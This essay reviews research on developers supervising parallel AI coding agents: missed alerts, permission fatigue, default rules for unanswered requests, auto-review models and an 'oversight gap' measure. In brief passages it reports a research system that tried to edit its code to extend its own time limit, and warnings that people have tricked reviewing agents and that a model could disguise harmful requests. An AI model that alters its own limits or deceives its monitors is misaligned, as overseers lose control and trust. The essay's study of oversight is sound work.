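All 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 said that coordinating and monitoring parallel agents took extra effort. They typically ran three sessions at once. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, for example by splitting a monitor between several windows. They watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch screens to check on it. With either arrangement, developers often missed an update if they looked away even briefly.

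A stopped spinner is a weak cue because nothing appears on the screen to catch the eye, and the spinner may stop whether the agent has finished, failed or asked a question. This may help explain why developers most reliably missed requests for clarification and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response. From time to time they found an agent that had been waiting for an answer. One developer, who felt "like a quarterback across three sessions", occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in one session.

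Before starting, developers also commonly chose a main task to follow closely and planned to put off reviewing secondary tasks until later. Many had only a rough idea of when that would be. Seven of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results, which helped them resume a session once they returned to it.

The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents work. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. The researchers suggest the developers could manage without closer monitoring because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. An agent that works for hours leaves more time to forget a check, and a late check may also waste more work. Developers said agents often failed to recover when corrected partway through. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the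 instructions and start again. If the developer looks at C's plan too late, she may therefore lose the whole run, not just the steps after the mistake.

Corrections also create new reviews. Developers felt they had to reread all the code each time an agent fixed something, because the agent might have changed other parts too. If the developer finds a fault in agent B's code, sends it back and turns to agent D, she has to remember to review B's code again.

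### A dashboard as a set of cues

Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Columbia University built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's usual programs. The planning part compares tickets (short descriptions of coding jobs), warns if two would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each job and in what order. A second part records and summarises each session. The third is a dashboard with a card for each task, arranged in columns for finished, current and upcoming work.

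The dashboard updates about every two and a half seconds. A language model searches the agents' logs for long inactivity, errors, requests for input and reports that a task is finished. In the first three cases, the card turns yellow and blinks, with a one-line explanation or the agent's question. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and shows a request to check the result. The task moves to the finished column only after the developer confirms it. The table shows how these rules apply to the four agents from the earlier example.

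| Agent | Situation | Its card |
|---|---|---|
| A | Needs permission to change the database | Turns yellow, blinks and shows the request |
| B | Has finished, but nobody has read the code | Turns green and asks for a check |
| C | Is working, and the developer means to look at its plan in ten minutes | Stays blue, the colour for a running task |
| D | Has stalled | Turns yellow and blinks after a long period without activity |

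The dashboard helps most with D because the blinking card gives the developer an event to respond to when an agent stalls. Blinking is a sensible choice, since flashing aids, unlike static ones, helped people in the air traffic simulations.

Agent A's card stays yellow until the agent resumes work. If the developer reads A's question and then takes a phone call, the card should still be blinking when she hangs up. The hospital software in Houston, by contrast, removed an alert as soon as a doctor opened it.

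B's card separates the agent's report that it has finished from the developer's acceptance of the work. Until she confirms the result, the card shows that she still has to review B's work. It is the least noticeable of the three cues because green cards do not blink. She can also confirm the result without reading the code.

The dashboard doesn't help with C, because it shows what the agents are doing but doesn't record what the developer intends. The closest feature is a star that marks a task as worth checking first. The star could point her to C, but it would not show when to look or remind her that she was worried about the customer records.

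### Sixteen developers and twelve tickets

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from one company. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. In a survey before the trial, 11 agreed that they often failed to notice when an agent finished, stalled or became blocked. When returning to a session, 11 of the 16 struggled to recall what it had accomplished, and 15 found it difficult to work out why the agent had made its decisions.

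Each developer worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, with up to 20 minutes per app to work on six tickets. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. Half of the developers started with ParallelPilot, and each app was paired equally often with each setup, so practice or an easier app should not explain the results.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant |
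|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
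| Trust in the output (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The 16 developers finished 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. Fourteen finished all six tickets with it, compared with eight without it, so a longer list might have produced a larger gap. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their own setup.

The extra output may have had little to do with the cues. Everyone used the whole package, so the trial cannot separate the dashboard's effect from the planning tool's. But developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most with ParallelPilot also tended to gain most in tickets finished. Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most tended to feel more efficient, but showed no clear gain in tickets. These correlations, from only 16 people, suggest that the tool raised output mainly by keeping agents from getting in each other's way.

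The large gain in noticing is based on the developers' own ratings. Developers who never saw that an agent was waiting would have no reason to lower their scores. People may also rate a new tool generously when they have just been shown it.

Several developers said better awareness had not given them more control, partly because knowing that an agent was stuck did not tell them how to help it. Two said that in their usual workflow, switching between sessions refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing, because they had to piece it together again. They did this less with the dashboard, and one described "giving up my internal representation". Another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. A dashboard may therefore make people less likely to forget that a review is due but more likely to forget what they meant to check, though nobody has tested this.

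The trial provides little evidence about forgotten reviews. The researchers left code review out of the task, so nobody had finished code like B's to read. No check had to wait until after lunch or the next day. The researchers also did not measure how many questions went unanswered or for how long, although their screen recordings and time-stamped logs might have allowed it. A photograph from the trial shows one developer dealing with a stalled agent while an idle task from an earlier round sits untouched on the laptop. The developer may have forgotten the task or deliberately left it for later.

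### Using agents to watch other agents

Some developers have other agents do part of the watching. Park and colleagues divided supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, instructing the agent to correct its work, correcting it by hand, and updating files that guide later work. In their framework, a waiting developer starts reviewing when the agent finishes. A deferred review would be forgotten at this step, because the developer has to learn that the agent has finished and remember to go back. The researchers had little chance to see this happen, since they watched each of their 19 developers work on one task for about 40 minutes.

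They found more ways of handling the step in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. One developer had set up agents to detect when another agent got "hung or stuck in place" and help it recover, which could solve D's problem without involving the developer. Another built a relay that passes messages between two agents. If anything odd happens, the relay stops and alerts its owner, so if the owner misses the alert, the work is delayed but doesn't continue unchecked.

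Another developer preferred hooks to written instructions. Hooks are small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. An agent may give an instruction less weight as its context fills up, but a hook runs every time. By the same reasoning, a timer should be more reliable than an assistant's promise to remind someone.

One developer used a "wrap-up" routine that saves what they are doing and the next steps to a file before they leave, as a reminder for when they return. Such a file would preserve the developer's doubt about C's plan, but she would still have to come back to it. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so these examples show what some developers do, not how common or effective it is.

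*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how Groth's system changed over about two months. Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac apps. He usually had several agent threads open and carried information between them himself. When he began using agents to coordinate the others, he had each thread's title show whether it needed him. A green circle meant that a pull request was ready for his decision, a yellow one meant that the agent needed input, and a red one meant that it was stuck.

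Groth later dropped the circles because the Claude app already showed the state of each thread. He still needed to see each thread's state but no longer had to keep it updated in the titles. He kept the symbols that show a thread's purpose, such as a bug fix. Like ParallelPilot's colours, the circles showed what an agent needed but not what Groth had decided to come back to.

Each area of his work now has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, follows up on them and brings him the agents' questions in a single thread. Another orchestrator keeps a list of open work across the company, follows up on anything that has stalled and sends him a digest every morning. An earlier version, which ran on OpenAI's Codex, worked less well for him, and he often went into individual threads himself. He credits the improvement to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

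A morning digest would suit B, whose code can wait overnight, but it would come far too late for C. With the digest, Groth also has to rely on the orchestrator to judge what he needs to see, like the Anthropic engineer whose assistant filters requests from his other agents.

The volume of work makes this dependence hard to avoid. Groth merged 662 pull requests for one app in five days, about 132 a day. Even if he had reviewed them for eight hours a day, he would have had less than four minutes for each. Agents review the changes in his system, so he probably never intended to read most of them himself. He reports how much work he completed, but not how many reviews he meant to do and missed.

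### Requests that become familiar

A developer can also return to a request promptly but give it almost no attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another objected to clicking something every ten seconds when the agent was supposed to save time.

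Of the respondents, 76.6% checked requests more carefully when they involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. A's request to change the database would probably get a closer look than a request to read a file, but this would be less likely if A had already asked to change the database nine times that morning.

This matters for a developer who intends to refuse one kind of request, such as any change to the customer records. If she no longer reads the requests, their wording will not remind her of that decision. Salerno and colleagues did not ask about such intentions, or about requests that people saw and put off.

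They warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a person wants, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. If a tool learned from the developer's hurried approvals and began approving similar requests for her, she would no longer see the request that should have reminded her to refuse.

Time pressure can also lead people to defer reviews. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they would have the agent generate the code, read none of it, test it later and ship it if it worked. That test is then the only check, and the person has to remember it at the busiest moment.

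### Reviews that take place and still fail

Even a developer who returns on time and tries to check the work may miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent before handing it in. Two of the six functions were correct, and two had a defect that made the automated checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

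Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that participants would have caught the other defects by reading more slowly.

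Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often delegate work to AI agents were not detectably better than others at finding the agent's mistakes.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with failed checks, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If C's plan turns out to be wrong, the developer may read B's code more carefully straight afterwards, but she may not if she looks at D in between and finds nothing wrong.

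These results imply a limit to what reminders can achieve. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the developer catches 39% of the silent defects in code she reviews, but forgets a quarter of her reviews. She would then catch about 30 of every 100 silent defects overall. Perfect reminders would raise that to 39, and she would still miss 61. The real percentages will differ, since most participants were not advanced programmers and the researchers designed the defects to be easy to miss.

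The participants also had only one task at a time and never had to postpone a review. A developer who returns to B's code after an hour with other agents may have forgotten why she wanted to read it. She might well do worse than the participants, but no experiment has compared immediate and postponed reviews of an agent's work.

### Lapses that nobody can report

Interviews and surveys depend on memory, and people can't report a forgotten review they never discovered. Salerno and colleagues note that their interviewees may misremember events, and Park and colleagues note that part of their framework rests on developers' reflections after the fact.

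The lapses that people discover are not a fair sample. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom realised only when the output went wrong that they had checked it poorly. One had accepted an article citation from an AI and later found that the article did not exist. If agent B's code seems to work, the developer gets no such signal that she forgot to review it, whereas agent A sits idle until she finds it. This may be why the lapses in Long and colleagues' interviews mostly involve agents that were stuck or waiting. Finished work that nobody read could be just as common without anyone reporting it.

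The survey answers have the same weakness, because developers could report only the missed changes they had noticed. Eleven said they often missed changes in an agent's status. The other five may have missed fewer, or may have noticed fewer of their misses.

The samples are also narrow. Long and colleagues recruited people from one company for both their interviews and their trial, and 12 of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* worked for Microsoft. Most of the people in these studies volunteered, and Salerno and colleagues say their sample may lean towards people with strong views about permissions.

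A trial could avoid relying on developers to recall what they missed if the researcher chose the checks they had to remember, as psychologists do. Developers could run several agents for an afternoon and be told to look at one agent's plan after ten minutes and to read another's code once a test passed. Half of them would have a dashboard like ParallelPilot's. The researcher would know every check that was due and could count the missed ones, including those the developers would never have mentioned in an interview.

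## What happens to a request that nobody answers

The harm from a missed review depends largely on what the agent does in the meantime. A system's default rule determines what it does with a request that nobody answers. If the developer forgets agent A's request to change the database, A might wait for a week, give up after ten minutes or make the change anyway, depending on its software and settings.

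Default rules cover only requests. A has made one, and B makes one if its finished code can't go into use until someone approves it. C has made no request, because only the developer knows about the ten-minute check. She can bring C under a rule by making it stop after planning and submit the plan for approval, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can do. The request then prompts her to check, so she doesn't have to keep track of the time.

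### Waiting without limit

Several products wait until someone answers. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, a permission request pauses the agent and can stay open indefinitely. If the answer might take longer than the program can keep running, the program can save the session, shut down and resume later. It can also announce the request by Slack, email or push notification, but only if someone sets that up. OpenAI's coding agent also pauses until it gets an answer to an approval request, according to OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness*. *Prompts & approvals*, the security company Dreadnode's documentation for its agents, describes prompts that never expire.

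A developer can be reminded of a forgotten request by the agent's waiting only if she can see that it is waiting. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen that lists a person's background sessions in Claude Code, with those that need her input near the top. While the screen is open, Claude Code notifies her when a session starts to need input, finishes or fails. If she is working in an ordinary session, a count of waiting agents stays at the bottom of the window until she answers them. The count of finished agents appears there only briefly, and only when no agent is waiting. The reminder of A's request therefore lasts longer than the notice that B has finished.

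The list shows B under "Ready for review" if B has a pull request that needs a review. Finished sessions without one go under "Completed", along with sessions that failed or that someone stopped. When the screen is full, the software collapses the extra completed rows into a single line that gives only their number. If B left code without a pull request, its row could be hidden this way.

The developer may also think she has answered A when she hasn't. She can reply to an agent's question from the list, but a reply to a permission prompt only joins a queue of messages. A keeps waiting until she opens its session and answers the prompt there.

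A request may also never reach the screen. *Co-work teammate silently stalls when agent calls AskUserQuestion*, a copy of a bug report about Anthropic's desktop software, describes agents that stopped to ask a question the app did not display. The system logged the stall after five minutes, but the user saw nothing. This is a single report, but it shows that a user can miss a stalled agent as easily as a finished one.

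### Refusing when time runs out

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows ten minutes for certain approvals. If nobody answers in that time, the call fails and the agent continues its turn.

Under some settings, the software denies requests immediately. Dreadnode's autonomous mode denies every request so that the agent can keep going without a person. Codex users can switch off whole categories of prompt, and Codex then rejects those requests without showing them to anyone (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Guardian Approval*).

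Automatically refusing an unanswered request protects the database but can mislead the agent. Dreadnode's agents can't tell an automatic denial from a real one, and they either pick a default or abandon that part of the task. Agent A might therefore work around an objection that the developer, who was on the phone, never made. Telling the agent "nobody answered" would be more accurate than telling it "no". Refusal also removes the stalled agent that would have reminded the developer of the request, so she needs a list of expired requests instead.

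### Taking silence as an answer

Claude Code sometimes asks the user to choose between options, such as which database to use. For a short time in the summer of 2026, it answered some of these questions itself. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user's post from July, describes how the agent asked a question, waited 60 seconds, picked an answer and carried on.

Thariq, the Claude Code developer responsible for the change, explained in an online discussion that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. Thariq apologised for not making the change optional or announcing it in the release notes, and had not intended the question tool as a safety gate, though some users treated it as one. One user agreed that the blocking was a real problem, having left Claude to work for hours and returned to find that it had asked a question early on and spent much of that time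 waiting for an answer.

According to an Anthropic release note, Claude Code no longer continues past an unanswered question unless the user turns on a timer. The timer can be as short as 60 seconds, and when it runs out, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected, according to *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026). Each user sets the timer individually, so a project can't impose it on everyone.

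OpenAI's Codex had a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that a question could carry an optional time limit, after which Codex might choose an answer. At the end of July there was no official setting to turn this off. By September, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) described questions that users could skip or return to, so the timer may no longer work as it did. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of Cursor, another coding program, reports that a question tool timed out and left the chat in a broken state.

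These timers applied to questions, not to requests for permission. But an answer can settle what the agent does next. If A asks whether to keep the old customer table or delete it, and the timer selects "delete", the developer gets no say unless a separate permission prompt follows.

### Warning first, or acting first

Under another rule, the agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone stops it. The simulated aircraft that fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds followed this rule. If the developer forgets to respond, the action goes ahead, just as it does when silence counts as approval. But the announcement includes a deadline, whereas a request with a timer she doesn't know about looks as if it has no deadline.

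An agent can also act without asking and leave the review until afterwards. OpenAI's documentation lists a setting under which Codex never stops for approval. Claude Code's background sessions normally commit and upload finished code without asking, but they do not merge it into the main version. If the developer forgets to review B's code, she loses time, but customers don't receive the unreviewed change.

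A default rule is only reliable if the agent can't alter it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of a system for automating research, run by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent that can edit the ten-minute limit on its own requests could do the same.

### Passing requests to another reviewer

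A system can pass an unanswered request to a second person. This carries a risk, because doctors were less likely to follow up on the Houston alerts when two of them received the same one. Transferring responsibility at a set time should work better than sharing it from the start, since only one person is responsible for the request at any moment.

Software companies have mostly turned to a second model instead, which reviews requests straight away so they don't have to wait for a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works freely. In the paper's illustrative count of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713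 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

Anthropic made a similar system, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Of the testers, 13.6% stopped the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the developer has with her customers' database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is large, and the comparison counts only requests that people answered, so it leaves out the additional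 loss from forgotten requests, which a reviewing model avoids.

Both systems mainly check for harmful or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, so a model does not take over every review. Codex's reviewing agent would not see C follow a bad plan within its own sandbox, and B's code could be safe to write but wrong for customers. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people have misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless.

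The few requests that still reach the developer may be easier to forget. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the developer may have gone hours without a request and stopped looking for one. Like the rare targets in the air traffic simulations, these requests may need a more noticeable cue than common ones.

### What forgetting costs under each rule

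The table assumes that C has to submit its plan and that B's code normally needs approval before it goes into use.

| Default rule | A: database change | B: finished code | C: plan | What would reveal the forgotten review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | A sits idle | The code stays out of use | C sits idle | Idle agents and a list of unmerged code |
| Lapse into refusal | A does without the change or tries another way | Good code may stay out of use | C drops or redraws a plan that may have been sound | A log of expired requests |
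| Lapse into approval | The change goes ahead unchecked | Unread code goes into use | C builds on an unread plan | A log that separates expired timers from real answers |
| Proceed unless vetoed in time | As above, but after a warning | As above, but after a warning | As above, but after a warning | The warning, or later a log of actions nobody vetoed |
| Act first, review later | The change has happened and may be hard to undo | Unread code is already in use | C may have to redo its work | Nothing, unless software lists work without a review |
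| Pass to another reviewer | The other reviewer may decide wrongly | The other reviewer may miss a fault | The other reviewer may not know her doubt | The other reviewer's record of the decision |

The best rule differs between agents. Agent A should wait, because a mistaken change may be irreversible and would do more harm than leaving the agent idle. Agent B can start another task while its code awaits review, provided the code stays on a list that someone reads. Agent C could reasonably carry on after a warning if its work is easy to discard.

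### Four lost reviews a week

Suppose a developer defers 40 reviews a day and forgets 2% of them, or an average of four in a five-day week. The 2% is invented, but it is lower than most of the rates in the laboratory experiments. If the lapses are independent, fewer than one week in 50 will pass without a forgotten review.

If every agent stops until she answers, each lost review stalls one agent. If she runs four agents and rediscovers none of the stalled ones, all four would be idle after an average week, and she would almost certainly notice. Waiting therefore limits how many reviews can be lost. The limit is weaker for finished code, because if two of the four lost reviews concern code like B's and those agents move on to new tasks, only two agents stall.

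If the system refuses any request left unanswered for ten minutes, no agent stays stalled, but the log gains four expired requests a week. If the agents act before review instead, the four missed reviews don't show up at all, and about 200 can build up over 50 working weeks.

If she checked a random tenth of the week's changes for recorded reviews, she would find at least one of the four lost reviews in about a third of weeks, since 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. A full search like the VA's could find all four if the records were accurate.

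### Stale approvals

A delayed request can lead to a stale approval, which is one given after the facts behind the request have changed. Suppose A asks at 14:00 to change the database and gives the 16:00 deadline. The developer puts the request off, remembers it at 17:00 and approves it. She has done what she intended, but the change disrupts customers who are using the database again.

The request may look no different at 17:00. She only meant to clear an old item from her list, but to see the problem she has to notice the deadline and compare it with the current time. Other changes may not appear in the request at all. For example, if B's new code has started using a table that A wants to delete, A's explanation that nothing uses the table is now false, although it was true when A wrote it.

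An approval can also go stale between the decision and the action. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) covers systems that store a paused agent and resume it when the answer arrives, as OpenAI's toolkit for building agents allows. Holloran recommends checking a person's permissions again when the action runs, because roles may have changed while the request sat in a queue. He also warns that a resumed program can carry out the same approval twice, for example after a crash. Giving each action a number and refusing to run the same number twice prevents this.

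Just before agent A changes the database, ordinary software can check that it is still before 16:00 and that nothing uses the table, and cancel the approval if either condition no longer holds. GitHub does something similar when it cancels an approval after new code arrives. A simpler but cruder method is to let approvals expire. OpenClaw, for instance, does not keep an approval after the run that requested it ends. Either method may lead to a new request, which the developer could also forget, but the database stays unchanged.

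### The oversight gap

A simple subtraction gives the oversight gap:

oversight gap = reviews required − reviews that took place

A review counts only if the person or system named in the rules examined the current version of the item while the result could still change the outcome. An approval that the developer clicked without reading does not count, and neither does an approval of an earlier version. If she reads C's plan after C has finished building on it, that is useful, but it is not the review she meant to do.

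Suppose a week's work requires 300 reviews. The developer forgets four, openly declines 16 for lack of time and approves ten without reading them, so 30 reviews, or 10%, are not done. A count of her refusals would find only 16 of these, and a comparison of the agents' work with the recorded approvals would find 20, because the ten unread approvals look like real ones.

Forgetting accounts for only four of the 30 in this example, but it can do more harm than an open refusal. If the developer says she won't have time to read B's code, a colleague can read it or keep it out of use. If she forgets, the colleague may assume she has read it. Suppose the code handles refunds, and a tester runs only a quick check because the developer was supposed to review it in detail. Her lapse has then weakened the testing too.

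A silent drop is therefore worst when other people rely on the review, the work goes ahead without it and the damage is hard to undo. It matters much less for A under a waiting rule, because the database stays unchanged whether the reviewer forgets or refuses. An open refusal can be worse overall if nobody takes over. A developer who declines to review any database changes then leaves all of them unchecked, while one who forgets 2% of them leaves only that 2% unchecked.

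The reports of questions that timed out or never appeared describe wasted hours and choices that users did not make, but not damage from a late review. As with the unanswered pull requests, investigators could rarely show that someone had meant to do the review. The Houston hospital study came closer to recording the harm because it listed the diagnoses that eventually followed the missed scans.

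### Responsibility without support

Every default rule that ends with "ask the user" assumes that the user can answer well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers, users and the organisations that deploy agents should share oversight, but that it now falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to review and double-check but give them very little help doing so. The same person has to pursue her own goal, approve actions along the way and foresee their consequences.

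Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when she has to step in. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of AI-assisted writing and reasoning, so it shows that the risk is plausible but doesn't establish how fast an agent supervisor's judgement declines.

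Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, published by the research institute Data & Society, led them to a similar conclusion. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Without that support and the authority to act, users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

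On this view, blaming the developer for forgetting B would be a mistake if her company gave her seven agents and no time for reviews. Passi and Singh want organisations to assign oversight only to people who are also given the time, training and authority for it. Mitchell and colleagues add training in recognising fatigue, rotation of supervisors and deliberate pauses in the software that help people think. Rotation might protect attention, but a deferred review can get lost in a handover unless the outgoing supervisor writes it down.

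AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues for fewer, better-chosen reviews, based on how much is at stake in an action and whether someone can undo it. Agents should carry out reversible, low-stakes actions without asking and make them easy to undo. Reversible, high-stakes actions should also go ahead, then appear in a digest that the person reads at a time she has chosen. A fixed rule should decide irreversible, low-stakes actions, so that a person has to approve only irreversible, high-stakes actions on the spot.

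Under this method, A's request would still go to the developer at once, and B's code could go into the digest if she can easily reverse it. The method doesn't suit C, because it is based on whether she can undo a mistake and ignores how fast the harm grows.

Anthropic's figures give this approach some support. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each matters more, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

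Fewer separate reviews would save the developer time but might not reduce how many she forgets. Suppose that of her 40 deferred reviews a day, 34 move into a digest and six stay separate. If she forgets the digest on 2% of days and each separate review 2% of the time, she forgets an average of 0.8 reviews a day, the same as without a digest, but whenever she forgets the digest she misses 34 reviews at once. A digest reduces forgetting only if she remembers it more reliably than she remembered the separate reviews, which is likely if she reads it at the same time each morning and notices when it is missing.

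If instead 20 of the 40 need no review, she forgets 0.4 reviews a day. A reminder that halved her rate of forgetting would have the same effect, and she can use both methods. Dropping reviews also gives her more time for the rest. But it shrinks the oversight gap by definition, because the system now requires fewer reviews. Someone should therefore check a sample of the actions that no longer need one, to confirm that they are minor or easy to undo.

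### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some software used in hiring and credit decisions. Many coding agents would probably not count as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to watch for anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, intervene, and interpret, reverse, override or disregard its output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

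These duties concern what a person is able to do and the conditions in which she does it. A developer who could have stopped A's database change but forgot to review it may have had every ability on the list, so the Act applies to a forgotten review only indirectly. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the software hides unanswered requests or approves them after a minute, or that a supervisor with more requests than she can read lacks the necessary support. Both arguments are about how the company set up the work, and neither requires proof that the developer forgot.
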